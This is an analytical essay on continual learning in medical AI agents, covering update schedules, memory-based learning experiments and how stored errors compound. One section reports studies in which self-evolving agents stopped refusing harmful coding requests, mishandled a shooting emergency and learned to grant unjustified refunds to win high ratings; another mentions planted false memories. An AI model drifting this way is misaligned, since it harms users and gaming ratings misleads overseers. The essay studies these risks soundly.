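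The correction about the drug will also go out of date. *Prediction of antimicrobial resistance from MALDI-TOF mass spectra using machine learning* (2025) describes models that use a laboratory measurement of bacteria to predict which antibiotics will fail. Their accuracy fell within 6 to 12 months, possibly because the bacteria had changed. A stored note about local resistance therefore needs a date and someone to review it.

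The clinic could combine fresh documents with learning. In this case, it could also do without learning by adding the laboratory's resistance figures to the document collection and updating them regularly. Learning from cases is more useful when nobody would otherwise write the correction down, or when the correction cannot wait for the next release.

### Updating without learning in use

Most of this evidence supports updating a system, but not necessarily online learning. In the Perth simulation, monthly retraining did about as well as weekly retraining, with average errors of 2.7 and 2.6 beds a day, while longer intervals generally did worse. In a second simulation, of a hospital that treats both adults and children, the same group found no detectable difference between retraining every three months and every six (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026, *Simulation of covariate and concept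 drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*). Both schedules cut the average error from 7.4 beds a day to between 4.0 and 4.5. The error still grew over the years, perhaps because each retraining used all the old data and so gave recent patients little weight. For the resistance models, *Prediction of antimicrobial resistance* recommends retraining twice a year as the practical choice, although it describes continuous updating as the ideal.

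Keeping up with new guidelines rarely requires updating a system much more often than monthly. NICE took 29 days on average to publish a change to its living guidelines after deciding it was needed. A clinic that updated its system monthly would add about two weeks to that delay on average, if each update included everything published up to that day.

Defenders of online learning can reply that scheduled updates rarely happen. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed publications on 56 prediction models that hospitals and clinics had put into use, and found reports of updates to only seven (13%). The true figure may be higher, since a hospital can update a model without publishing the change. Well-known exceptions include QRISK, a British calculator of cardiovascular risk that its developers revise every year (*Continual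 updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, 2021).

Some of the obstacles are legal or financial. Davis, Walsh and Matheny point out that the licence for a commercial model may forbid a hospital to retrain it, and small hospitals may lack the data and staff. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) adds that maintenance has long depended by default on user complaints.

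This is a fair criticism of how hospitals have maintained their software, but it gives little support to online learning. Retraining can even make a model worse if the model's own advice has changed the treatments in the new data. Davis, Embí and Matheny include continuous learning among the ways to prevent decay, but they want someone to keep monitoring such models in case their performance deteriorates. A clinic that cannot find the staff to test two releases a year will probably struggle to check what its system stores every day.

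## What medical agents have gained from learning by experience

A medical AI system might improve with practice, as doctors do, even if its knowledge never went out of date. Since 2024, several research groups have built medical agents that learn from the cases they handle while their weights stay fixed, and all report gains. The gains tend to shrink when the patients or questions come from a new source. In the main experiments, the agents learned from cases whose correct answers were already on file.

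### Learning in a simulated hospital

These systems learn by keeping notes. They handle a case, check their answer against a reference answer, write down a record or a lesson, and retrieve it when a similar case comes up.

In medicine, the approach goes back to *Agent Hospital* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a simulation built at Tsinghua University in which language models played the patients, nurses and doctors. GPT-3.5 generated the patients from textbook descriptions of eight respiratory diseases, including asthma, influenza and COVID-19. For each patient, the doctor agent had to choose one of sixteen examinations, one of the eight diseases and one of three treatment plans. The simulation assigned each patient's disease at the start, so it could mark the answers without a doctor labelling any cases.

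If the agent was right, the system stored the question, answer and reasoning in a library of records. If it was wrong, the agent compared its answer with the correct one, wrote a general principle and tried the same question again with the principle in its prompt. The system kept the principle only if the second attempt succeeded. This check is an early example of an entry gate, which decides whether a new item may enter the memory.

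The gate is fairly weak because it tests a principle only on the case that produced it. Suppose the agent wrongly allowed the man with an eGFR of 43 to start metformin, then wrote the principle "no metformin below an eGFR of 45". The second attempt would succeed, so the principle would go into memory. It could then mislead the system about patients who already take the drug and may be able to continue.

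Before training, the agent got fewer than 40% of the test answers right on each of the three tasks. During training on 10,000 simulated patients, its best results were 88% for examinations, 95.6% for diagnoses and 77.6% for treatments. Records and principles each helped on their own, but the agent did best with both. For one patient with two weeks of throat discomfort and a dry cough, it chose the wrong treatment with only principles and the wrong examination with only records, but got everything right with both.

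GPT-3.5 generated both the training and test patients from the same textbook, so the agent may partly have learned how GPT-3.5 writes patient cases. Li and colleagues also tested the agent on real exam questions about respiratory diseases, where it scored 93.06%. But by then it could also draw on practice questions generated from a medical news site and the Merck Manuals, a standard reference work, and these may have contributed as much to its score as its experience with patients did.

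Later simulations made the consultation more realistic. In MedAgentSim (2025), by Almansoori, Kumar and Cholakkal, the doctor agent has to question a patient agent and get test results from a measurement agent. Zhu and colleagues describe its learning method as experience replay, in which the agent reuses what it stored from earlier cases. *OpenHospital* (2026) reports that doctor agents in another simulation raised their diagnostic accuracy from 48% to 57% over 22 batches of training. The precision of their test orders, which falls when they order needless tests, rose from 45% to 61%. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes systems that learn differently, by changing their own workflow, for instance by adding a specialist agent for a type of case they have got wrong.

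### Gains on exam questions

Murugesan and colleagues call their system AMR, and Shi and colleagues call theirs EMR. Each group removed parts of its system to see which parts mattered.

| System and model | Version | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMR, GPT-4o | Agents without memory | 80% | 78% |
| AMR, GPT-4o | Corrective feedback only | 82% | 80.4% |
| AMR, GPT-4o | Memory of past cases only | 86% | 82% |
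| AMR, GPT-4o | Feedback and memory | 90% | 87.4% |
| AMR, GPT-4o | Feedback, memory and document retrieval | 93.2% | 90% |
| EMR, Qwen3-8B | One model, no agents or library | 70.2% | 66.5% |
| EMR, Qwen3-8B | Agents without the library | 74.3% | 71.2% |
| EMR, Qwen3-8B | Library without the specialist agents | 78.1% | 75.4% |
| EMR, Qwen3-8B | Agents and library | 81.0% | 78.8% |

In AMR, feedback and memory together added ten points on MedQA, more than the sum of their separate effects. That makes sense, since a correction is of little use if the agents cannot find it again. But part of the gain only brought the team level with a single model. Murugesan and colleagues list GPT-4 alone at 86.1% on MedQA, and their team scored lower than that without memory. On MedMCQA, the team beat GPT-4 even without memory.

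Shi and colleagues' results suggest that a library of lessons helps more than specialist agents, at least on exam questions. Qwen3-8B scored higher with only the library than with only the specialists. The most general lessons helped most. Removing the top-level principles lowered the MedQA score by 4.6 points, while removing the stored cases lowered it by only 1.2. This is a safety concern, because general rules also do the most damage when they are wrong. Lessons from failures helped too, and scores were 2.6 points lower when the library held only lessons from successes.

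About half of the gain was specific to the exam. A library built from MedQA questions raised the MedQA score by 6.7 points, while one built from MedMCQA raised it by 3.2. On MedMCQA, the exam's own library added 7.5 points and the MedQA library added 3.5. Lessons transferred better between models than between exams. Qwen3-8B scored higher with a library written by GPT-4o (83.9%) than with its own (81.0%), and Qwen's library raised DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, from 86.2% to 92.5%. An operator could therefore have the best available model write the lessons offline, then check them and release them to a cheaper system. Shi and colleagues report that building a library takes about $5 and two hours per 100 questions.

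### Gains on hospital records

The best evidence from real patients comes from *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The study used the records of 2,400 people who came to a Boston hospital with acute abdominal pain and had one of four conditions, such as appendicitis or pancreatitis. Its agent, DxEvolve, starts with the patient's history and must request each physical examination, blood test or scan to see its result. After each training case, it writes a note on how to recognise similar patients, which tests to order and how to weigh the findings.

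The researchers built the memory from up to 2,000 patients and tested it on 400 others. The notes raised accuracy by an average of 9.1% compared with the same agent without them, whereas searching guidelines and PubMed added only 0.9%. Nearly all the improvement came from the first 1,000 patients. The next 1,000 added less than 1%, although the stronger models were still improving at the end.

Ren and colleagues then tested the Boston notes at a hospital in China. For three conditions that the notes covered, DxEvolve's accuracy was 10.2% higher than an older agent's from another group, but only 5% higher than its own without the notes. For two conditions that the notes did not cover, the gains were 17.1% and 4.5%, based on just 50 patients. The 5% and 4.5% gains measure what experience contributed. Experience helped in another country and even with new diseases, but only about half as much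 as in Boston.

When it ran on the strongest models, DxEvolve also correctly diagnosed 90.4% of a separate set of 80 Boston patients, compared with 88.8% for doctors in an earlier study. The agent's result is more impressive because the doctors had the whole record and it did not, but the difference is about one patient.

Two doctors rated 40 of the notes without knowing when the agent had written them. Notes from the first 300 patients averaged 4.17 out of 5, and notes from the last 300 or so averaged 4.47. Notes that came from earlier misdiagnoses also turned up unusually often in cases where the memory corrected an error. Both findings suggest that the agent was learning something medically sensible. But if a clinic wanted doctors to approve every note, they would have to read 2,000.

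### Three passes through the same 500 cases

Zhang's simulated consultations show in the most detail what happens as a memory grows. A single doctor agent running on Qwen-Turbo worked through 500 cases once without memory, then three times with it. The memory started empty and carried over between passes. After each case, the manager model, which had access to the reference diagnosis, could add lessons to the memory. Zhang also tested the agent on 200 new cases, once without memory and once with the memory from the third pass.

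In the results below, strict accuracy is the share of cases in which the diagnosis earned full marks. S is the manager's mark for the whole answer, and the utility U also counts the cost of questions and tests.

| Cases | Memory | Strict accuracy | S | Turns per case | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 repeated | None | 9.2% | 0.246 | 6.1 | −0.040 |
| 500 repeated | First pass | 13.6% | 0.261 | 6.3 | −0.029 |
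| 500 repeated | Second pass | 27.6% | 0.377 | 5.7 | 0.050 |
| 500 repeated | Third pass | 34.2% | 0.430 | 5.4 | 0.089 |
| 200 new | None | 26.0% | 0.335 | 6.6 | 0.019 |
| 200 new | From the third pass | 29.5% | 0.385 | 5.7 | 0.068 |

Strict accuracy rose from 9.2% to 34.2%, but a clinic should not expect a similar gain. From the second pass onward, the agent was seeing the same cases again, and its memory contained lessons about them that the manager had written knowing the diagnoses. The agent may have become better at diagnosis, or it may just have retrieved the notes on that patient. Zhang acknowledges that the design combines repeated exposure with the growth of the memory. An experimenter could separate the two by giving the agent an equally large memory built from different patients.

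The first pass is a better guide, because most patients in a clinic are new to the system. Strict accuracy rose by 4.4 points, and S hardly changed. In the first 100 cases, S was 0.008 higher with memory than without. In the last 100 it was 0.021 higher, so several hundred marked cases had produced a small advantage. S fell during the pass both with and without memory, presumably because the later cases were harder.

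### What carried over to new patients

Zhang compared the agent with and without memory on seven measures across the 200 new cases. Testing seven independent measures gives about a 30% chance of at least one spurious "significant" result, so Zhang applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. Two differences remained significant after the correction. With memory, the agent needed 0.915 fewer turns per case, and its utility was 0.0483 higher.

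Utility already includes the number of turns, so the gain in utility and the drop in turns are not independent results. By Zhang's formula, fewer turns account for nearly two-fifths of the utility gain. Most of the rest comes from the rise in S, which was not statistically significant by itself. Strict accuracy rose by 3.5 points (95% interval: −3.5 to +10.5). The memory clearly made consultations shorter, but the test was too small to tell whether it made the diagnoses more accurate.

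The agent also continued to add to its memory during this test. In another experiment, Zhang kept the memory fixed, as it would be in a frozen system that came with a library of lessons. For each of 100 cases, the agent received relevant rules, rules chosen to mismatch the case, or none. Relevant rules did not significantly improve any of nine measures compared with no rules. Compared with mismatched rules, their only significant effect was that the agent ordered more tests, 1.50 per case instead of 1.22. With only 100 cases, a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected.

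The automatic marking seems sound enough for such comparisons. Two physicians independently marked 80 of the outputs and agreed with each other in 91% of cases on whether the diagnosis was at least mostly correct. One agreed with the automatic marker in 86% of cases and the other in 90%.

### Whether old skills survive

A memory that helps with new cases could make the agent worse at old ones. Zhang checks for this with a measure called backward transfer. The 500 cases form ten blocks of 50. Zhang compares the agent's score on each earlier block just after it has learned from that block with its score on the same block at the end:

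BWT = average of (A_K,j − A_j,j) over blocks j = 1 to K − 1

A_k,j is the score on block j after the agent has learned from every block up to k, and K is the last block. If the agent scores 0.30 on block 2 just after learning from it and 0.28 at the end, block 2 contributes −0.02 to the average. A negative average means the agent has become worse at the earlier blocks.

The result was −0.0087 for S, with a 95% interval from −0.034 to 0.017, and −0.0099 for utility. Zhang therefore found no clear sign of forgetting, but the interval for S includes a loss of 0.034, which would matter for an agent that averaged about 0.26 in its first pass with memory.

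This is only partly reassuring, because Zhang's memory never deletes or merges entries, and it held 4,500 of them by the end of the third pass. An old lesson can stop working only if newer ones displace it from the three rules that the agent sees. A library that merges its entries, like Shi and colleagues', can lose lessons in more ways. Backward transfer is also an average, so it can hide a dangerous loss. It could be zero even if the agent got better at recognising colds and worse at recognising heart attacks.

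Zhang also tried to simulate drift by changing the symptom combinations and test requirements mid-run. On the changed cases, S rose by 0.118 with memory and by 0.108 without it. These cases were probably just easier, so we can learn little from the experiment about how a learning agent would cope with a real change in medicine.

### What a second opinion adds

Zhang tested consultation between agents with memory switched off. When the Qwen-Turbo doctor could consult a second Qwen-Turbo agent, it ordered about half as many tests, 0.66 per case instead of 1.37. When it could consult Kimi-K2.5, a stronger model, it ordered 0.90 tests per case but took more turns. Neither consultant significantly improved accuracy, S or utility. A stronger doctor, GLM-5, also ordered fewer tests and took more turns when it could consult another copy of GLM-5. Its strict accuracy was 33% with consultation and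 32% without.

Fewer tests could mean less waste, or that the consultant's opinion had replaced evidence. In the metformin case, a second agent's view that the kidneys are probably fine is no substitute for an eGFR. Zhang's memory experiments also used a single doctor agent, so they don't show how a team of agents would perform if each kept its own memory.

### Weaker models than today's

Most of these experiments used models far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. Li and colleagues used GPT-3.5 in their simulation, and AMR ran on GPT-4o. Ren and colleagues chose models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, so that patient records could stay on local computers. Zhang's memory results all come from Qwen-Turbo.

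Replacing a weak model with a better one may help more than improving its memory. On 80 of Zhang's repeated cases, GLM-5 with no memory got 37.5% of the diagnoses exactly right, compared with 10% for Qwen-Turbo. This gap is about as large as Qwen-Turbo's improvement over three passes through cases it had already seen. An operator could get the same improvement by changing the model in a scheduled update.

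The best current models may still gain from experience. In Ren and colleagues' study, weaker models stopped improving sooner, perhaps because they were less able to draw lessons from unusual cases. Exam scores won't show whether current models would benefit, because EMR already scored 96.8% on MedQA with GPT-4o, which left little room for improvement. To find out, someone would have to repeat the hospital experiments with current models.

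### Learning without an answer key

A more serious objection is that all five main systems learned from an answer key, which a live service does not have. AMR and EMR need one to separate successes from mistakes. In DxEvolve, the model that writes the notes receives the correct diagnosis and the list of tests the patient's doctors ordered, so some of the experience in those notes is the doctors', copied from the chart. In a clinic, feedback on an answer may come late, be wrong or never arrive.

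Li and colleagues say that their method has the advantage of using no hand-labelled data. This is an advantage within the simulation, but only because the simulator sets the disease, so the correct diagnosis is already known. Zhu and colleagues call the transfer of skills from simulation to real clinics a critical challenge, and *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) cautions that success with simulated cases does not establish clinical validity.

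The other researchers mostly concede the point. Zhang does not regard the scores as evidence that an agent is ready for use. Murugesan and colleagues note that they tested their feedback only on past exam questions, and that a growing memory may fill with duplicates and less relevant cases. Shi and colleagues admit that faulty reasoning can enter the library even with an answer key, and call for better checks. Ren and colleagues reply that doctors can read, correct or withdraw any note, and propose studies in which clinicians work with the agent on new patients.

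Hospitals often establish a diagnosis eventually. For appendicitis, surgery or a scan may settle the diagnosis within days, and the system could write its lesson then. But a clinic that has to wait for the diagnosis anyway could also collect the lessons, test them together and release them as a new version. Most of these studies did something close to this. AMR, EMR and DxEvolve each built a memory from cases with known answers and then tested it on other cases. Their results are good evidence for including a library of lessons in a scheduled update, but much weaker evidence for letting a system write its own lessons while patients rely on it.

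Some researchers have tried to do without the answer key. MedZERO, for example, relies on agreement among its agents instead. But Shi and colleagues found that agents sometimes fall into "collective hallucination", reinforcing one another's false assumptions. EMR can store such a case as a warning if it has an answer key, but otherwise it could store the case as a success and retrieve it for the next patient.

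## How errors compound when a system learns from its own answers

If a system uses a wrong answer from its memory for the next patient and then stores the new answer too, one mistake can lead to others. Errors may still level off at a tolerable rate, depending on how closely the agents follow their memory and how many wrong answers get into it.

### What counts as compounding

Errors compound when those already stored raise the rate at which a system makes and stores new ones. This requires a loop in which stored errors affect later answers and those answers go back into the memory. A system with a fixed library can repeat one bad entry for years, but that entry will not make its error rate climb. In *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024) credit a similar idea to Adam and colleagues, who in 2022 used the term "error amplification"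 for healthcare software whose predictions get worse over time because of its own earlier errors.

Compounding is different from a chain of mistakes inside one answer. If one agent misreads an eGFR of 25 as 52, the nephrologist agent may reason from the wrong number and the Summarizer may repeat it with confidence. That can harm the patient, but it doesn't affect the next one unless the system stores something from the case.

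Errors can also accumulate without compounding. Suppose an import program garbles one drug label every month. The system holds 12 garbled labels after a year and 24 after two, but the old ones did not cause the new ones. The permanent faults in the update-interval model accumulated this way.

A system that learns while in use can also forget things it had right. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that agents with fixed weights did worse on old tasks after they updated their memory with new tasks. Its remedy is to make a memory entry harder to change the more often the agent's own checks have supported it. This reduces forgetting, but it could also entrench an error that the agent keeps confirming.

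### One wrong rule about metformin

Suppose the system has stored the rule "below an eGFR of 30, halve the metformin dose". Under the US label, these patients should not take metformin at all. A doctor asks about a woman with an eGFR of 26, the nephrologist agent retrieves the rule, and the system recommends half the usual dose. This reuse of a stored error in a later answer is called error propagation.

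The system files the woman's case, and then 20 more like it. Eventually a pharmacist spots the rule and deletes it, but the 21 cases handled under that rule are still in the memory, each with a recommendation for half a dose. The next time a model reviews the kidney cases for lessons, it finds a consistent pattern and writes much the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction.

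To remove the error permanently, someone also has to find the cases that the rule influenced and any other rules derived from those cases. This is practical only if the system records each stored item's provenance, meaning the cases, sources and earlier entries it came from.

Wang and colleagues split the chance that one bad rule leads to another into three factors. Let q be the chance that the cases behind a new rule include at least one that the system handled with a bad rule in view, α the chance that the new rule is then also bad, and η the chance that the system then stores it in memory. The probability that a new rule is bad and enters memory this way is q × α × η. If the three values were 50%, 40% and 50%, this would happen with one new rule in ten. An operator can lower any of the three, for instance by excluding cases handled with a bad rule in view (which lowers q) or by checking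 new rules before storing them (which lowers η).

### A model with invented numbers

How far can this go? In the following model, all the numbers are invented. Let m be the share of the memory that is wrong, and e the share of new answers that are wrong. Even with a flawless memory the system makes some mistakes, at a rate e₀. Assume that wrong entries raise the error rate in proportion to their share:

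e = e₀ + k·m

The number k measures how strongly the memory affects the answers. At k = 0, the agents ignore the memory. At k = 0.6, a system with an entirely wrong memory would have an error rate 60 percentage points higher than one with a flawless memory.

If the system stores every answer, new entries are wrong at the rate e, so m moves toward e. The process settles when the two are equal, which gives:

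e = e₀/(1 − k)

With e₀ = 5% and k = 0.6, the error rate settles at 12.5%. With k = 0.9 it settles at 50%, and with k = 0.95 every answer is eventually wrong.

An entry gate would remove nearly all the compounding, even if it admitted 20% of wrong answers along with 90% of right ones. The wrong share of new entries would then be 0.2e/(0.2e + 0.9(1 − e)), and errors would settle at about 5.8% for k = 0.6 and 6.3% for k = 0.9.

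It can take a long time to reach these levels, because the old entries dilute the new ones. If the memory starts with n₀ correct entries, the system stores every answer and the total has grown to n, then:

m = [e₀/(1 − k)] × [1 − (n₀/n)^(1 − k)]

The table gives the error rate e for a system that starts at 5%.

| k | Memory 10 times its first size | Memory 100 times its first size | Final level | Final level with the gate |
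|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 9.5% | 11.3% | 12.5% | 5.8% |
| 0.9 | 14.3% | 21.6% | 50% | 6.3% |
| 0.95 | 15.3% | 24.5% | 100% | 6.4% |

The last two systems look almost the same after their memory has grown tenfold, although one will end up wrong half the time and the other always. A short trial would show that the error rate was rising, but not how high it would go.

The gate's benefit depends on the ratio between the shares of wrong and right answers it admits. If it admitted 60% of wrong answers instead of 20%, errors would settle at 8.5% for k = 0.6 and 13.4% for k = 0.9. A gate that makes the same mistakes as the agents may admit wrong answers as often as right ones on the questions where the agents fail, and would not help on those questions.

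The model also treats the memory as one pool, whereas agents retrieve only the most similar entries. Suppose 1,000 stored cases include six about metformin in severe kidney disease, and four of the six are wrong. Those four are 0.4% of the memory but two-thirds of the cases the nephrologist agent retrieves for that question. An operator who tracks only overall accuracy could miss a topic on which the system already performs badly.

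The share of wrong answers also doesn't have to rise in proportion to the share of wrong entries. If 30% of the relevant entries were wrong, an agent that followed the majority of five retrieved cases would give about 16% wrong answers, and the share of wrong entries would gradually fall. If 70% were wrong, it would give about 84% wrong answers, and the share would keep growing. The first few cases on a new topic would therefore matter a great deal.

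### How closely agents follow their memory

The fullest study of the loop is *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which tested three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini, on long sequences of tasks. One wrote code to answer questions about real hospital records, another planned short routes for a self-driving car, and the third identified attacks on networked devices. Each began with 100 to 180 stored examples and followed one of four policies: add nothing, add every answer, add the answers a language model approved, or add those close enough to the correct answer.

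| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every answer | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Answers that matched the key | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

On the first two tasks, agents that stored everything did worse than agents that learned nothing, and on the third they did about the same. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to "experience-following", meaning that the more a new question resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. They saw the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on the driving task.

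To isolate the effect of stored errors, the researchers reran the driving task with the same retrieved examples but replaced each stored route with the correct one. The agent did better straight away. Under the policies that stored every answer or relied on a model's approval, the gap between the two runs widened over time. This is fairly direct evidence of compounding, because an error that only repeated itself would leave a steady gap. Some of the widening may have come from the growth of the memory, since a larger memory offers closer matches and agents copy close matches more faithfully. That would also mean that k rises as the memory fills.

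On hospital records, accuracy was nearly double that of the fixed memory, even though more than half of the answers the approving model let in must have been wrong. It let in about 1,780 of roughly 2,400 answers, and fewer than a third of all the answers were right. "Approval" here was just the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. This presumably kept out code that failed to run, and code that runs can be a useful example even if it gives the wrong number, whereas a wrong recommendation about metformin is much less useful as an example.

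Deleting bad entries helped only when the results were judged reliably. Xiong and colleagues removed entries that the agent had retrieved several times with poor results. Accuracy on hospital records rose from 38.9% to 42.7% when they judged the results against the correct answers. But when a language model judged the results, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, perhaps because the model threw out good entries.

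Two other experiments allow a rough guess at k. In *MemDoctor* (2026), planting false values in an agent's memory of earlier conversations raised its failure rate by 43 percentage points compared with a harmless edit. This suggests a k of about 0.43 for questions that depend on the altered entry. The agent cited the false entry in 97% of its wrong answers. When asked to look for a fault without knowing that the answer was wrong, it found none in two-thirds of these cases.

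In the other experiment, Wang and colleagues gave an agent either useful or deliberately wrong rules for 30 tasks in a simulated set of phone and computer apps. The agent completed 40% of the tasks with the useful rules and 20% with the wrong ones, which gives a k of about 0.2. It completed 23% with no rules, so it did only slightly worse with wrong rules than with none. If values between 0.2 and 0.43 held in medicine, a system that began with 5% errors and stored everything would settle at between 6% and 9%. I would not put much weight on that range, because the tasks are so different, but it suggests that runaway errors are not inevitable.

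*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) found that agents often ignore or misuse condensed lessons, which is another reason to expect a lower k for stored rules. If agents ignore their lessons, errors will not compound through them, but the system will also gain little from learning.

### Rules built on earlier rules

A memory of rules can get worse even when every case the rules were drawn from is correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, 2026) gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 visual puzzles that it could solve every time without memory. The model went through the same puzzles one at a time, with the correct solutions available, and updated its written lessons after each. After ten rounds it solved only about 53% of them. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the puzzles in one pass, it still solved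 them all.

Zhang and colleagues describe the damage as distortion, in which the model merged lessons from unrelated puzzles or dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. This was not ordinary forgetting, because the model had not moved on to new tasks. In the metformin example, "do not start metformin between 30 and 45" might become "do not give metformin below 45". The second rule would wrongly stop treatment for some patients who already take the drug.

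They then restricted what the model could do when it updated its memory, to find out which step did the harm.

| How GPT-5.4 updated its memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only added lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons, without rewriting any | 64.0% |
| Only added lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the original cases and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

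The comparison between 50% and 70% is the most informative about compounding. In both versions the model only added lessons, but in one it could see its earlier lessons while writing new ones. The 20-point difference suggests that flaws in the old lessons influenced the new ones.

These results suggest a risk for medical systems that merge their lessons, as Shi and colleagues' system does. That system improved on medical exams, but lessons can help at first, and Zhang and colleagues found that the harm often came only after many updates. The safest approach for a clinic is probably to keep every original case and occasionally rewrite the rules from those cases, instead of editing the rules after each patient.

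More capable models also declined. Zhang and colleagues gave four of them full control over their own memory for 400 steps. GPT-5.5 began at 78%, peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 58% to 48%, but it still did better than the 40% it scored without memory, so the decline does not always erase the benefit of memory.

### Throwing the rules away

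Wang and colleagues propose a more radical solution called Anti-Persistence, in which the system keeps records of what happened but not the rules it draws from them. For each new task, the system looks up similar past tasks and chooses how to use their records. It can show them to the agent unchanged, extract a pattern from the successes, draw up a strategy, or list mistakes to avoid. To choose, it scores each option by averaging how well that option worked on similar tasks, with slightly more weight on recent results. It then subtracts a small penalty for extra work and adds a bonus for options it has seldom tried. Once the task is over, it deletes any guidance it produced.

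The researchers tested this on household chores in a text game, online shopping and school science experiments, using three models with downloadable weights. Each agent had ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round they froze the memory and tested the agent on tasks it had not trained on. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task, the final success rates were:

| What the agent kept | Average success |
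|---|---|
| No memory | 40.6% |
| Rules only | 49.0% |
| Rules and past records | 49.3% |
| Past records only | 53.5% |
| Past records, with temporary rules | 59.9% |

On average, stored rules were better than no memory but worse than the plain records. In some combinations, though, they were worse than no memory. ExpeL, an older method that keeps general rules from past tasks, completed 7.2% of the household chores with the Llama-4-Scout model, compared with 29.3% without memory. The agents that kept only rules did not do worse than agents without memory in any of the nine combinations, so the harm seems to depend on how a system writes and uses its rules.

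Wang and colleagues also ran a version of their system that differed only in storing the rules instead of deleting them. The success rate on the chores fell from 54.7% to 26.7% with Llama-4-Scout, but only from 96.0% to 92.7% with Qwen3-Coder-Next. The stronger agent may have relied less on the rules or been better at ignoring bad ones.

The researchers traced each rule's ancestry to see whether flawed rules led to more flawed rules. They flagged a rule if agents did at least five percentage points worse on tasks where they retrieved it. In most of the settings they checked, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged, in one case by 55 percentage points. This fits the theory but does not prove it, because some rules may have been flagged only because they were used on harder tasks, and the published figures do not include the number of rules in each group.

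Among agents that stored rules, success at online shopping rose from 38.7% to 46.0% when GPT-5.5 screened each new rule before it entered the memory. But adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered success from 56.0% to 44.0%. So a rule can pass a sensible check and still be less useful than advice written for the task at hand.

Anti-Persistence would not fully solve the metformin problem. After each question, the system would delete the rule about halving the dose, but it would keep the 21 cases in which it gave that advice and could draw the same false lesson from them every time. The method also relies on knowing whether each past attempt succeeded. A text game shows this immediately, but a clinic may not find out.

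### Correct lessons that make a system less safe

A system's behaviour can deteriorate even if its memory contains no false statements. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent collect strategies from ordinary software tasks over three rounds. The agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful programs before it had this memory, but only 54.4% afterwards. The share of requests it fulfilled rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Nobody had planted anything harmful in the memory. Presumably the strategies were all about completing tasks, and the agent applied them to tasks it should have declined.

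The same group wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, finance and medicine. In each, the agent saw a history of actions and the feedback they had received, followed by a new request. In one medical case, a patient had been shot, and the agent only offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Seven leading models of 2025 gave unsafe responses about 72% of the time on average when they were shown the history, and none without it. The researchers designed the cases to provoke this failure, so the figure doesn't measure how often it would happen in practice. The results show that a record of past success can lead a model to mishandle an obvious emergency that it would otherwise handle safely.

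In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent behaved acceptably for more than 50 rounds and then deteriorated suddenly at round 60. The logs showed that it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The model with invented numbers would not have predicted this, since it counts every entry equally and one more bad entry barely changes m. One influential rule can cause a sudden decline that hundreds of bad cases would not. A long period without problems is therefore weak evidence that a learning system is stable.

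Shao and colleagues added an instruction to treat memories only as references and decide each case independently. The refusal rate for harmful coding requests recovered from 54.4% to 66.9%, and unsafe responses in the 40 cases fell from about 72% to 51%. An operator can easily add such an instruction, but most of the problem remained.

### When the lessons go into the weights

An operator could instead train a model on the system's past answers. The best-known risk is model collapse, which *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) brought to wide attention. When each generation of a model learns from the output of the one before, the models' output gradually drifts away from the real data. Rare cases are especially likely to be lost. Suppose a disease accounts for one case in 1,000, and a model generates 1,000 cases to train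 its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them includes the disease, which leaves the successor no example to learn from.

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) reports something similar with medical text and images. Across more than 800,000 generated items, the models increasingly depicted generic patients while remaining falsely confident. Physicians who did not know the documents' source judged the AI-written ones clinically useless after two generations. This happened without any human checking, a condition most clinics would not accept.

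According to *Grounded Scaling* (2026), Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that models avoid collapse if developers add generated data to the original data instead of replacing it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) offers a proof that collapse is inevitable when generated data completely replaces real data, but argues that it is not inevitable if developers keep even 1% real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a result showing that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving further. These findings are compatible, because a model can stop improving without collapsing. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a model stays stable only if the share of real data remains high enough.

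Checking generated data before training on it also helps, just as checking entries before storing them helps a memory. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which models did much better when they trained only on generated examples that had passed a check, and sometimes better than with a full set of human-written ones. The quality of the checker limits this benefit. *Grounded Scaling* argues that over many rounds a model converges on whatever its checker accepts, and so learns the checker's mistakes.

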